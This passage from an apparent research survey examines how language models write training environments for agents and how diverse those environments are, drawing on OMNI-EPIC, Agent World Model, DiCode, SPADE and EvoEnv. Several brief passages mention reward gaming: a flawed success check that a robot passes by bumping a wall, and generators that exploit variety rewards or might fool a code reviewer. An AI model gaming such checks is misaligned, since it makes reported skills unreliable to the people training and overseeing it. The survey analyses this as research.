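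OMNI-EPIC measured the spread of its tasks with a text embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. It embedded each task's description and code, reduced the result to two dimensions, divided the plane into a grid and counted the cells that contained at least one task. The full system filled significantly more cells than a version without the archive and a version without the interestingness model, with three runs of each. In five shorter runs with real training, it also produced more tasks that robots solved and that a language model judged interesting.

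Three runs are very few for a significance test. Even if every OMNI-EPIC run beat every run of a control, that ordering would come up by chance one time in 20, so an exact version of the test cannot give a p-value below 0.05. The reported "p < 0.05" presumably comes from an approximation. The direction of the result is still plausible, and it also held for coarser grids.

The success check is not reliable enough for the loop. Faldor and colleagues had 50 people watch videos of robots attempting tasks, and their judgments agreed with the check 72.7% of the time. For example, one published program describes a task in which the robot must push a box against a wall, climb onto the box and jump on top of the wall. Its success function returns "true" if the robot is touching the wall at all, so a robot that drives around the box and bumps into the wall passes. The archive would then list wall-climbing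 as a learned skill, and the generator might build harder climbing tasks on it.

Faldor and colleagues acknowledge their system's limits. It writes code only for the PyBullet physics simulator, so it is not yet Darwin complete. It trains a separate specialist for each task, and they offer no evidence that these generalize to other tasks. They also can't rule out that the generator reproduces environments from its training data, although they searched for copies online and found none.

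### A thousand database applications

*Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the missing evidence on generalization. Its pipeline, Agent World Model, produces environments in which language model agents call software tools, such as a function that cancels an order. Each environment is a small application with its own database.

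The pipeline gives a language model 100 popular website names as examples, from which it invents further applications. A second step keeps only those that create, read, update and delete records, which excludes news sites, for instance. The pipeline then discards any application whose embedding is too similar to that of an earlier one (a cosine similarity of 0.85 or more), and limits how many come from common categories such as online shopping. This leaves 1,000 scenarios. For each one, the model writes ten user tasks, then a database that could support them, sample records, a set of tools, and code that checks whether the agent has changed the database correctly. An average environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code. Every 100 environments cost about $57.

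Wang and colleagues trained three sizes of the open model Qwen3 on 526 of these environments and tested them on three existing benchmarks of tool use. The middle-sized model's scores rose from 53.8 to 65.9, from 26.4 to 33.5, and from 6.7 to 11.2. For the smallest model, training on only 10 environments made performance much worse, training on 100 improved it substantially, and training on all 526 improved it further.

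These results show that environments written by a language model can teach skills that carry over to other software, but not that the model's distribution over environments was good, because no experiment changed the mix while holding the number and quality of environments fixed. The closest comparison is with EnvScaler, which builds 191 environments from existing sets of tasks. At the middle size, EnvScaler's agent did better on the second benchmark (39.4 against 33.5) and worse on the other two. Wang and colleagues suspect that EnvScaler's source tasks overlap with the second benchmark. If so, the distribution closer to the test did better, as one would expect if training environments act as a prior.

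Wang and colleagues also compared three generators on 100 environments each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote working environment code 99% of the time, GPT-5 87% and the open model Qwen3.5 77%. The average embedding distance between two environments was almost the same for all three, at 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35. They conclude that the diversity comes from the pipeline's design, not the model.

That conclusion is a problem for the view that credits the model's own distribution, but it is stronger than the numbers support. The three models could also produce similar averages if they had learned much the same distribution from much the same text, or if they all wrote software for the same list of scenarios. The average distance within each set also doesn't show whether the three sets overlap.

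The other diversity results are less reassuring than they first appear. As the pool grew to 1,000, embedding diversity held steady and the number of topics kept rising. A structural comparison of the code found no duplicated functions between environments. But a pipeline that deletes anything with a similar embedding will tend to keep embedding diversity steady, whatever the model writes. The paper's own random sample of 100 scenarios also includes three pet-sitting services (PawSitter, SitBuddy and WalkLoop), two pet supply shops and two veterinary services. A person who set out to cover the range of useful software seems unlikely to give 7% of the scenarios to pets.

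### Tasks that no agent solved

The agents left 24% to 28% of the training tasks unsolved, depending on the size of the model. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the tasks are hard. That would count in favour of the generator, since agents would soon have nothing left to learn from a distribution full of easy tasks.

The figure is easier to interpret alongside the number of attempts per task, which averaged at most about 30 for the two smaller models. They trained for up to 96 steps on a set of 3,315 tasks, and each step used 64 tasks with 16 attempts at each. The largest model trained for only 32 steps, which could cover at most 2,048 of the tasks, so its figure presumably includes only the tasks it trained on.

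Some of the tasks were also impossible. When Wang and colleagues had two language models inspect 100 environments, the models found bugs in 74% and 83% of them, and judged that bugs completely blocked 14% and 11.5% of the tasks. If those rates hold for the training set, broken software could account for about half of the tasks that no agent solved. A blocked task has zero regret, like a maze with a walled-off goal. The pipeline's checks mostly test whether code runs, so they miss many of these tasks.

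### How much of the credit belongs to the model

The controls in OMNI-EPIC are the most direct evidence against relying on the generator alone. The version without an archive and the version without a request for interesting tasks both produced a narrower range of tasks than the full system, though they used the same language model. In further tests, each a single run, small changes to the prompt had large effects. Robots learned 16 tasks in the standard run, 7 when the prompt included no failed tasks, and 5 when it included random examples from the archive instead of similar ones. They learned none when the prompt left out the request for learnable tasks. These changes should have mattered much less if the model's own distribution were good enough without help.

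The temperature setting weakens this evidence. Faldor and colleagues list a temperature of 0 for every language model in OMNI-EPIC, so the generator almost always writes its most probable answer to a given prompt. Most of the variety in the tasks must therefore come from the archive examples, which change from round to round. Without an archive, the generator would get nearly the same prompt each time and write nearly the same task. If the control ran at this setting, it shows how narrow the model's most probable answer is, but gives little evidence about the distribution the model would produce at a temperature of 1.

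The measure of diversity is a separate problem, because an embedding reflects what a text is about, and two environments with very different descriptions can work in much the same way. One task from the long run is set on a construction site, where the robot must put bricks, metal scraps and planks in the right bins while avoiding a bulldozer and an excavator that swings its arm. In the code, the excavator is a sphere that moves in a circle, "picking up" a brick means touching it, and a bin is a solid block that the brick has to touch. The robot is therefore pushing boxes against other boxes while avoiding two moving objects. The words "bulldozer" and "excavator" still appear throughout the code, which helps place the task in its own part of the plot.

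A plainer example comes from the shorter run, where one task is to push a cube into a target zone on "a large static platform" and another is to do the same in "a large flat arena". In both tasks, the surface measures 50 by 50 metres, the cube is 2 metres wide and weighs 5 kilograms, and the target zone has a radius of 3 metres. The tasks differ in where the robot starts, how the reward works and when the episode ends. One may be a revision of the other, but counting them separately in an archive overstates how many different things a robot has to learn.

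Defenders of the view can fairly reply that the controls also come from language models. The archive contains almost nothing except the model's own earlier work, and the judge is another language model trained on human text. Neither requires a person to specify a space of environments. So if the full system does better than the bare generator, it does so by using more of the knowledge already in language models, and a separate check just applies that knowledge a second time. Faldor and colleagues add that judging an idea is often easier than having one, and that the whole archive doesn't fit in the model's prompt when it proposes a task.

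Hughes and colleagues offer some theoretical support for this view. They call a system open-ended, for a given observer, if its products keep surprising the observer but become more predictable as the observer studies earlier ones. A model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended by this definition, because an observer who has learned the dataset will eventually stop being surprised. They say that conditioning on context weakens this argument, since a model could keep recombining ideas from its context if something outside it checked which combinations were valid. In OMNI-EPIC, the context comes from the archive, and training the robot provides part of the check.

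The reply works, but it supports only the weaker claim that language models have enough knowledge to improve on their own draws. The original claim was that those draws are already a good sample of environments. People's choices also still affected the outcome. Faldor and colleagues chose the simulator and ruled out mazes in their prompt, so the environment that Dennis and colleagues built a parameter space around has almost no chance of appearing. Wang and colleagues chose the category caps and restricted the pipeline to applications that edit a database.

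A judge can also only reject what the generator proposes. If a kind of environment rarely appears in human writing, the generator may never propose it, and a judge trained on similar text cannot detect that it is missing. Using Claude to write and GPT-4o to judge helps only where the two models have different gaps. Training the generator to satisfy the judge could make matters worse. Zhang and colleagues expect that a model of interestingness used this way would eventually stop being a good guide to what is interesting, and they propose to keep updating it with human ratings.

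## The view that the distribution is too narrow to use uncorrected

A judge cannot add what the generator never writes, so it matters how much is missing. On a less favourable view, language models repeat the same few ideas so often that their output needs correcting before an agent trains on it. The argument is that each model reuses a few ideas, many of them shared with other models, that post-training narrows the range further, and that agents learn more from a broad set of tasks. There is evidence for each step, but most of it concerns metaphors, poems and coding problems rather than environments.

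### The same answers from different models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with a chatbot, such as a request for a motto for a social media page. They collected 50 responses to each request from each of more than 70 language models, and report 25 of the models in detail. They sampled at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, which left plenty of room for variety. In 79% of cases, one model's 50 responses to a request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Random pairs of responses to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

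That comparison makes the effect look larger than it is, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed responses from 43 of the original models and looked only at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified ideas. In the original study, 61% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, so there is still an effect, but the share is only about two to three times as high as among pairs with different ideas.

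In the best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind*, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their responses appeared to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each response compared time to. In the original data, 90% of responses used a river and 3% used weaving. In 750 new responses from 15 other models, the figures were 81% and 14%, and dozens of rarer comparisons made up the rest. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

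A distribution with one dominant idea and a long tail of rare ones is easier to correct than one with only two clusters. Seven of the 750 responses compared time to a book. At that rate, 100 responses would have a 61% chance of including at least one book, and a pipeline that keeps one example of each idea would give the book as much weight as the river. But the tail came largely from five models that often answered with a list of metaphors. Among responses that gave only one metaphor, the effective number of ideas was 1.9, so a generator built on a single model may have few rare ideas to recover.

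Models also differ in which words they use often. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) generated 1.1 million poems with 16 models, covering 15 poetic forms and 248 topics. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, but the Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of theirs, and no other model used it in more than 2%. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may not produce real diversity. These results suggest that combining them would help somewhat, because it would dilute the words that only one model family uses often, though not the words that all of them do.

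It is harder to establish whether people are more varied. In the poems, the most common 1% of rhyming pairs accounted for 31% to 50% of all rhymes, depending on the model, compared with 12% in a collection of 1,442 published human poems. Part of that gap probably comes from sample size. Each model wrote about 70,000 poems, and a larger sample contains more distinct pairs, so its top 1% includes more pairs. *Artificial Hivemind* has no human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small one with paid online participants, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. They also point out that people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so models that often make this comparison may be reproducing human habits accurately.

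### How training narrows the output

A language model first learns to predict text, then goes through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Jiang and colleagues cite studies that trace repetition to post-training, to training on text from other models, and to a lack of variety in the original data. Matthews and Hamilton cite findings that common post-training methods improve problem solving but reduce diversity across many outputs. The mathematics of these methods shows how they can reduce diversity.

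Preference tuning begins with people choosing between pairs of responses. In a common version, a separate reward model learns to score responses so that the difference between two scores equals the log-odds that a person prefers one to the other. If 60% of people prefer response A to response B, A's score is higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. The language model then learns to raise its average score r, with a penalty for moving away from its original distribution p₀:

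$$\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[r(x)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Apart from a constant, the whole expression equals −β times the divergence between p and the distribution

$$p^{*}(x)\;\propto\;p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

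so training that reaches its optimum ends at p*.

Suppose A and B are the only options and were equally likely at the start. With β = 1, the trained model writes A 60% of the time, which matches the share of people who prefer it. With β = 0.1, the odds of A become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model almost never writes B, although 40% of people prefer it. Even a slight preference among raters for familiar answers would grow in the same way.

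The same formula applies when the generator's reward is 1 for a program that passes the executability filter and 0 for one that fails. As β approaches zero, p* becomes the original distribution restricted to the programs that pass, which is the same result as filtering. In the earlier four-kind example, mazes with moving walls would again become much rarer relative to those with fixed walls. Programs that pass keep their original probabilities relative to one another, because the penalty preserves the ratios between equally rewarded outputs.

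Without the penalty, training can widen the gap in probability between equally good outputs. Consider a toy model that chooses among three options and has one adjustable score for each. Two options are correct, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and the third is wrong, with a probability of 0.6. Following the gradient of expected reward raises each correct option's score at a rate proportional to its current probability, so the more common one's score rises faster. By the time the wrong option has fallen to 0.01, the correct ones are at 0.95 and 0.04. Their ratio has grown from 3:1 to 24:1, although both earned the same reward throughout.

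In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve coding problems without this penalty and reported that the models' entropy fell during training. Those models only solved problems, but in SPADE one model both writes environments and solves them, so similar narrowing could spread to the environments it writes.

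None of this shows how much of the measured repetition comes from post-training. Comparing the same model before and after post-training would test this, but Matthews and Hamilton used only the tuned versions, and Jiang and colleagues leave the causes to future work.

Jiang and colleagues offer indirect evidence about reward models. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and found that reward models' scores correlated less strongly with the ratings among responses of similar quality. If a reward model gives equally good answers very different scores, the formula above will push the language model towards one of them. But correlations generally fall when the items are nearly equal, so the weaker correlation does not by itself show that the scores are less accurate.

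### Four kinds of problem or one

Narrow output would do little harm if agents learned just as much from many tasks of one kind. Sancaktar and colleagues tested this directly. A large language model, GPT-OSS 120B, wrote coding problems, and a smaller one, Qwen3-8B, practised on them. The problems came in four kinds:

- **Induction:** write a function that turns the given inputs into the given outputs.
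- **Abduction:** find an input that makes a given function produce a given output.
- **Deduction:** predict what a given function returns for a given input.
- **Fuzzing:** find a valid input that makes a given test of a function fail.

The paper calls each kind an environment, but in this report's terms each is closer to a family of environments. One training set contained 20,000 induction problems, and the other contained 5,000 of each kind. Training on the mixed set gave better results on two mathematics benchmarks. On a coding benchmark, the model trained on the mixed set solved slightly fewer problems at the first attempt but more when it had ten attempts. The induction-only model overfitted to easy problems and did worse on medium ones, which the mixed-set model avoided.

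Adding more problems of a familiar kind helped much less. Increasing the number of real contest problems from 25,000 to 81,000 did not bring a proportional gain. With the same amount of training, the original 25,000 plus 20,000 generated problems produced better results than the 81,000 real ones on most of the coding measures.

The experiment does not isolate variety as the cause of the gain in mathematics, though variety is the natural explanation. The researchers compared the mixture with induction problems alone, but not with 20,000 problems of any other single kind. One of the three added kinds might account for the whole gain. Deduction, for instance, requires step-by-step calculation. People, not the language model, chose the four kinds, and the model wrote the problems within each. The result supports correcting a narrow distribution, but it does not measure how narrow the model's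 own choice of kinds would have been.

Most developers could not easily measure this either. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) survey environments for language model agents in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*. They divide quality into correctness, diversity, complexity and fidelity, and find that methods for checking correctness are well established but the other three remain under-researched. A developer can therefore count the environments that work, but has few ways to tell how many different things they teach. For example, agents improved with more Agent World Model environments, but the number and variety of environments rose together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

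### From metaphors to environments

A model uses the same weights to write environments as it does to write metaphors, so some of its habits probably carry over. They may be harder to see in a program, which contains many more choices than a sentence. The earlier example had twenty independent choices, each with a favourite option that the model picks with probability 0.8. Nearly all the resulting programs differ, so a check for duplicates would find almost nothing wrong. Yet each favourite appears in 80% of the programs, much as "light" recurs in otherwise distinct poems.

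*LogicEnvGen* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a set of simulated homes covers the situations in which a robot should behave differently, which is closer to what an agent has to learn. In one task, the robot tidies a living room. The floor may have a doll, some other toy or no toy on it, and each case calls for a different action. There may or may not be a book to put away. The robot should clean a stain with wet wipes if there are any, and with a mop if not. This makes 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 branches. Any single room covers three of them, and a second room that differs only in its sofa adds none.

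LogicEnvGen has a language model write these branches as decision trees before it designs any rooms. An algorithm then selects combinations until every branch appears at least once. The living room has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, but three well-chosen ones cover every branch. For each selected combination, the language model picks the furniture and objects, and a constraint solver places them so that nothing floats or overlaps.

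Wang and colleagues compared their system with two room generators, Holodeck and I-Design, and two ways of prompting a language model. In the first, the model was asked to reason step by step and write a set of environments that covered every situation. In the second, called IFG, the model sampled short descriptions of possible situations and then wrote an environment for each. The table shows the average share of branches covered on 50 tasks with complex logic and on 100 simpler household tasks.

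| Method | Complex tasks, DeepSeek-v3.2 | Complex tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Complex tasks, Qwen2.5-72B | Simpler tasks, DeepSeek-v3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holodeck | 37.1% | 37.1% | 37.1% | 92.0% |
| I-Design | 37.1% | 37.1% | 37.1% | 92.0% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 73.1% | 89.5% | 66.2% | 96.7% |
| IFG | 91.8% | 95.4% | 93.0% | 98.3% |
| LogicEnvGen | 99.0% | 97.3% | 93.5% | 99.7% |

The paper's claim of 1.08 to 2.67 times greater diversity comes from the first column of figures. The upper end probably has little to do with language models' habits. Two different systems, Holodeck and I-Design, have identical coverage with all three language models. This would be expected if each made a single room per task, because a single room covers one branch of each tree no matter what designs it.

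The step-by-step prompt is a better test because it called for full coverage, and its output still missed 10% to 34% of the branches. IFG closed most of that gap, and with Qwen it came within a percentage point of LogicEnvGen. This suggests that the distribution is moderately narrow and that a fairly simple change of method can widen it.

Test environments with missing branches can fail to expose faulty programs. Wang and colleagues wrote three faulty robot programs for each complex task, one of which ignored some situations, such as a room without wipes. With DeepSeek, LogicEnvGen's environments exposed 93% of the faulty programs, while Holodeck's exposed 25%. If the same rooms were used for training, an agent that always found wipes would gain nothing by learning to use the mop.

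The study answers only part of the question about training distributions. It used the environments to test finished programs, not to train agents. Its coverage score depends only on whether a branch appears, so a set with one wipe-free room in a hundred scores the same as an even split. It also starts from a given list of tasks, so it measures variety within a task such as tidying a living room, but not whether a generator would produce anything other than household chores. The evidence on that point comes mainly from the systems described earlier, such as OMNI-EPIC, which produced a narrower range of tasks without its archive.

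### How much concentration to keep

Defenders of the model's distribution can reply that its concentration makes the tasks sensible, since a program drawn uniformly at random would almost never run. In the Crafter experiment from *OMNI*, the agent learned far less when tasks were sampled uniformly than when a language model helped select them, even though the list of tasks was ready-made.

Sancaktar and colleagues also found that breadth does not help in every respect. When they sorted problems by how often a language model solved them, sampling evenly from easy, medium and hard problems worked poorly because the easy ones dominated the learning. Training on medium problems alone gave the best balance of speed and generalization.

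Another experiment compared 3,036 unrelated problems with 1,012 groups of three, each containing an easy, a medium and a hard version of the same task. The unrelated problems were more diverse, but the related ones led to higher success on the medium and hard training problems when the curriculum moved from easy to hard. The differences on outside benchmarks were small. Still, a pipeline that deletes near-copies could remove some of these easier versions.

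Correction also takes computing time, and how much depends on what is being evened out. In the four-kind example, 72.5% of the generator's programs pass the filter, so each accepted environment takes about 1.4 attempts. To get equal numbers of all four kinds after filtering, 62% of the attempts would have to be mazes with moving walls, which usually fail, and each accepted environment would take about 4 attempts. Tripling the computing time may be worthwhile for a set of environments that an agent will train on many times.

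The drawbacks stay manageable in that case because someone has already named four sensible kinds. Without such a list, the meaning of "too narrow" depends on how one describes the possibilities, as the meaning of "equally likely" does.

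## The view that adaptive selection makes the starting distribution matter less

Perhaps nobody needs to name the kinds of environment in advance, because a training algorithm can track the agent's results and keep choosing environments the agent can still learn from. For example, once the agent has mastered mazes with fixed walls, it gets few of them, however often the generator writes them. On this view, how often the generator writes each kind of environment affects how quickly training finds useful ones, but has little effect on what the agent finally learns.

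### Why the original frequencies might not matter

Many recent systems train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at a task, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. It then makes attempts above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the rewards give the model no difference to learn from. With eight attempts, this happens less than 1% of the time on a task that the model solves half the time, but 66% of the time on a task that it solves 95% of the time.

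A common selection rule scores each environment by its learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. The score is highest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero when the agent always or never succeeds. A mastered task therefore scores close to zero, and the agent learns almost nothing from it, whether it makes up 1% or 60% of the pool.

Regret gives the argument a firmer theoretical basis. In the PAIRED algorithm of Dennis and colleagues, an adversary builds a maze, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, each try it several times. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The adversary and the antagonist learn to raise this number. The protagonist, which is the agent the researchers want to train, learns to lower it.

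The adversary gets no reward for a maze with a sealed-off goal, because both agents fail. Among mazes that only the antagonist solves, the easiest gives the adversary the most reward. Under the maze reward described earlier, an antagonist that reaches the goal after 50 of the 250 steps gets 0.82, while one that takes 150 steps gets 0.46. The adversary therefore gets the most reward from mazes just beyond the protagonist's ability, and has to build harder ones as the protagonist improves. Agents trained this way solved 40% of trials in the hand-designed labyrinth, while agents trained with domain randomization solved none.

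Dennis and colleagues prove that if the adversary and antagonist jointly play their best response and no player can gain by changing strategy, the protagonist minimizes its worst-case regret. At this equilibrium, the original distribution matters only through its support, because the worst case depends on which levels are possible, not on how common they are. In the invented game with five levels, the cautious policy has a worst-case regret of 25 whether a given level makes up 1% or 90% of the draws. Some researchers also see minimax regret as a safeguard against proxy goals.

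Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that training may never reach the equilibrium. The guarantee also weakens when the support includes nearly every program. Suppose two programs look identical to the agent, but one gives a reward of 1 for opening the left door and the other gives a reward of 1 for opening the right. Every policy has a regret of at least 0.5 in one of them. If the support includes both programs, a policy with a regret of 0.5 in every maze can have as good a worst case as a policy that solves every maze perfectly. The theorem is useful for mazes partly because a person chose a sensible Θ.

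### From choosing mazes to writing code

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) used the idea to train agents for Craftax, a survival game in which players need basic crafting and fighting skills before they can progress. Its system, DiCode, keeps an archive of levels and the agent's success rate on each. A level can become a parent if the agent solves it at least half the time but solves each of its existing variants less than a quarter of the time. DiCode is more likely to pick eligible levels with higher learnability.

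A language model then receives the parent's description and the agent's success rates, and writes a new level as code. The model can change the starting world, the rules and the goal. For example, one level provided workstations and materials for making iron armour, and a later variant removed them. DiCode agents reached an average return of 48.55 in the unmodified game, compared with 41.59 for the best baseline.

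That baseline was ordinary training without a curriculum. Two methods that selected among the game's random worlds, by estimated regret or by learnability, did no better than the baseline. Results from DiCode's variants also suggest that selection accounts for only part of the gain.

| Version of DiCode | Mean return |
|---|---|
| Full system, with a 235-billion-parameter generator | 48.55 |
| Random choice of parent level | 46.44 |
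| 80-billion-parameter generator | 45.88 |
| 30-billion-parameter generator | 44.38 |
| Generator sets only the goal | 42.82 |
| Generator sees neither the parent level nor the agent's success rates | 41.12 |

In the last version, the generator wrote levels from a fixed description of the game. The ablation changed only the generator's prompt, so the system presumably still replayed levels by learnability, but it did no better than ordinary training. The results for smaller generators are also evidence against the view, because the same selection rule helped less when a weaker generator wrote the levels.

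DiCode changes the generator's prompt but not its weights. SPADE, in which one model writes and solves environments, trains the generator as well. The model writes a hint for each environment, and Liu and colleagues estimate regret as the agent's average reward with the hint minus its average reward without it. The hint replaces PAIRED's antagonist. A large gap means the agent can solve the environment with help but not yet alone. This gap makes up 40% of the generator's reward, and the other 60% depends on keeping the agent's win rate between 40% and 60%. With a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE averaged 58.3 on eight benchmarks, compared with 53.0 for the best fixed set of environments and 50.2 before training.

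In *Envs-FORGE*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) start from 100 existing tasks that an agent solves by typing commands in a terminal. Their system measures the agent's pass rate on each task and chooses among six rewrites. Each rewrite deepens or broadens the task, and makes it harder, easier or merely different. They assume that a deep rewrite shifts the pass rate by 25 percentage points and a broad one by about 16, and the system picks the rewrite whose predicted pass rate is closest to 50%. For example, a task with a pass rate of 90% gets a deeper, harder version with a predicted rate of 65%.

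On one terminal benchmark, the trained agent's score rose from 40.0% to 49.2%, 2.4 points above the best method that gave every task the same kind of rewrite. Each method trained on 100 environments, so the gain didn't come from extra tasks. But every rewrite starts from an existing task, so the experiment is weak evidence about kinds of task that the starting set lacks.

### EvoEnv, from ten seeds to 840 environments

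*Learning to Build the Environment* (Shi, Liang et al., 2026) combines most of these ideas in a system called EvoEnv. One language model both writes the environments and solves them, starting from ten seed programs with no outside problems or answers. Each environment is a Python class that draws a problem at random, computes a reference answer, turns the problem into text and scores the model's reply.

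The scheme relies on tasks that are easier to program than to solve in words. A short program can sort any list of numbers, whereas a language model may make mistakes on a long one. Other tasks are hard to solve but easy to check. For example, a program can pick a few numbers, add them up, and mix in some others, and the task is to find any subset with that total. To check an answer, the program only has to add up its numbers and confirm that they were in the list. A model can therefore write tasks that it can't yet solve reliably.

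Every candidate goes through five layers of validation:

1. **L1:** the text contains Python that parses, with the required class and functions.
2. **L2:** the program runs with several random seeds and difficulty settings.
3. **L3:** the same seed always produces the same problem and answer.
4. **L4:** different seeds and difficulty settings produce different problems and answers.
5. **L5:** the scorer accepts the reference answer and rejects altered, malformed or wrongly typed ones, and the code that reads replies doesn't leak the answer.

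A program can pass all five checks and still compute the wrong thing. The model therefore reviews the code of each L5 candidate three times, and a single objection keeps the candidate out of the training pool. Shi and colleagues tested this on 79 environments, using GPT-5.4, a stronger model from OpenAI, as the reference. One review caught 34% of the environments that GPT-5.4 judged faulty, and three reviews caught 88%. GPT-5.4 judged four of the 44 environments that passed all three reviews to be faulty.

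The next check measures difficulty. The model attempts eight problems from the environment, and the share it solves, â, must be strictly between 0 and 1. Shi and colleagues expect this to stop faulty environments that the review missed, but it will not stop all of them. If the reference answer is wrong half the time, a perfect solver gets a pass rate of 0.5. Eight attempts also give a noisy estimate, so an environment whose problems the model solves 95% of the time still has a 34% chance of passing.

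The novelty gate compares each candidate with previously accepted environments. A separate embedding model represents the prompt and the problem-generating code, and the system finds the closest earlier match for each. The similarity s is the average of these two match scores, and the candidate's novelty is N = 1 − s. The gate excludes candidates with s of 0.80 or more from the pool.

The generator's reward combines validation, difficulty and novelty:

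$$R=Q+\mathbb{1}[\ell\ge 2]\;\gamma\,N .$$

Here ℓ is the highest layer that the candidate passes. Q is −1 if it fails L1, −0.5 if it stops after L1, −0.25 if it stops after L2, and 0 if it stops after L3 or L4. A candidate that passes L5 gets

$$Q=\exp\left(-\frac{(\hat a-0.3)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is highest at a pass rate of 30%. Shi and colleagues aim below 50% because environments of middling difficulty soon become too easy. The constant σ controls how quickly the reward falls on either side. The weight γ rises from 2 to 5 as recent environments become more alike. The review has no effect on this reward, so the generator gets no direct benefit from learning to fool the reviewer.

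With these settings, novelty can outweigh quality. Suppose a familiar environment passes every check at the ideal difficulty and has a novelty of 0.25, while an unusual one with a novelty of 0.6 gives inconsistent answers and stops after L2. At γ = 2, the familiar environment gets 1.5 and the unusual one gets 0.95. At γ = 5, they get 2.25 and 2.75. The unusual environment can't enter the pool, but training still makes the model more likely to write something similar. The generator still improved, with the share of candidates that passed L4 rising from 42% to 63% during one run.

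That run used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and lasted 100 steps. At 128 candidates a step, the model wrote about 12,800 programs, of which the system accepted 840, or 6.6%. The number-theory tag applied to 68.2% of the generated environments, and the modular-arithmetic and sequence tags to about 38% each. An environment can have several tags. Only one of the ten seeds has a number-theory label in the paper's list, although the tags may be broader than those labels.

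Selection did not even out the mix of subjects, and the reward did not require it to. Number theory suits the criteria because it is easy to program, easy to check and awkward to do in words. Shi and colleagues also count 45 structurally distinct families, but their rule allows heavy overlap. An environment with 17 tags counts as a new family even if it includes all 8 tags of an earlier one, because the two share fewer than half of their combined 17 tags.

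Training did improve performance elsewhere. In a separate run with the stronger Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the average score on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding rose from 72.4 to 74.8. Training the same model on RLVE, a fixed set of environments written by people, lowered its average to 69.2.

The ablation on Qwen3-4B-Thinking is the most informative result about selection. Across seven of the benchmarks, the gain was 2.4 points with the full reward, 0.6 without the diversity reward and 0.5 without the reward for validity and difficulty. Choosing environments of the right difficulty therefore brought little benefit unless the generator was also rewarded for diversity. The differences are small, and the paper doesn't report how much the results varied across training runs. More than half of the full system's gain came from two benchmarks that the researchers ran only once per model.

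### How much it costs to reach a rare environment

Selection can reweight only the environments that the generator proposes. If a kind of environment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing on each independent draw, it takes 10,000 draws on average to appear once, and about 30,000 for a 95% chance. The EvoEnv run made 12,800 draws, which would give a 72% chance of at least one appearance. If such environments passed the checks at the run's overall rate of 6.6%, the chance of accepting at least one would be 8%, and an accepted example would take about 152,000 draws on average.

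The methods that Wu and colleagues compared used 23,000 to 29,000 tokens for each verified environment, so a search through 10,000 verified environments would take roughly 250 million tokens. A large laboratory could generate that many, and the same draws would turn up many other rare kinds. But the number of tokens needed grows in inverse proportion to the probability of the kind being sought, and at one in a billion it would be 25 trillion. The agent also has to attempt each environment before the algorithm can tell whether it is useful.

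Defenders of adaptive selection reasonably reply that a search can proceed in steps. Suppose a rare environment requires three unusual features, which the generator adds with probabilities of 1/20, 1/20 and 1/25. The chance of getting all three at once is 1 in 10,000. If the archive keeps each partial success and the generator builds on it, the search takes only 20 + 20 + 25 = 65 draws on average. DiCode's use of parent levels follows this logic. When Mitsides and colleagues picked parents at random, the average return fell only slightly, but the agents' success rate against one late-game enemy fell from 14.7% to 0.6%.

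The shortcut works only if the algorithm keeps the intermediate environments, but it keeps the ones that suit the agent's current ability, and these may lead away from the missing kind. Without documents from its text corpus, SPADE's generator wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row, even though it still trained on the regret-based reward and had a memory of past environments. Liu and colleagues estimate that it produced about 4 effectively distinct environments per 100, compared with 68 with the corpus.

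A third version had the corpus but neither generator training nor the memory. It produced 70 distinct environments per 100, but the agent's benchmark average fell to 40.5, almost ten points below the untrained model's. So in SPADE, most of the variety came from outside documents, while training and memory made the environments useful to the agent. An explicit reward for variety may not replace the documents, since Liu and colleagues cite Ivison (2026) as finding that generators learn to exploit such rewards.

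Training the generator can change the probability that it writes a given kind of environment, which reweighting a finished pool can't do. In the earlier formula for preference tuning, a reward advantage of r multiplies the odds of an environment by e to the power r/β. Raising the probability of a kind from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 requires multiplying its odds by about 1,100, so r has to be about seven times β. That is feasible when β is small, as it often is. But the algorithm estimates its updates from environments that the generator has written. If the rare kind never comes up, its reward has no direct effect, and its probability rises only if training on related environments raises it.

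### A distribution that changes with the learner

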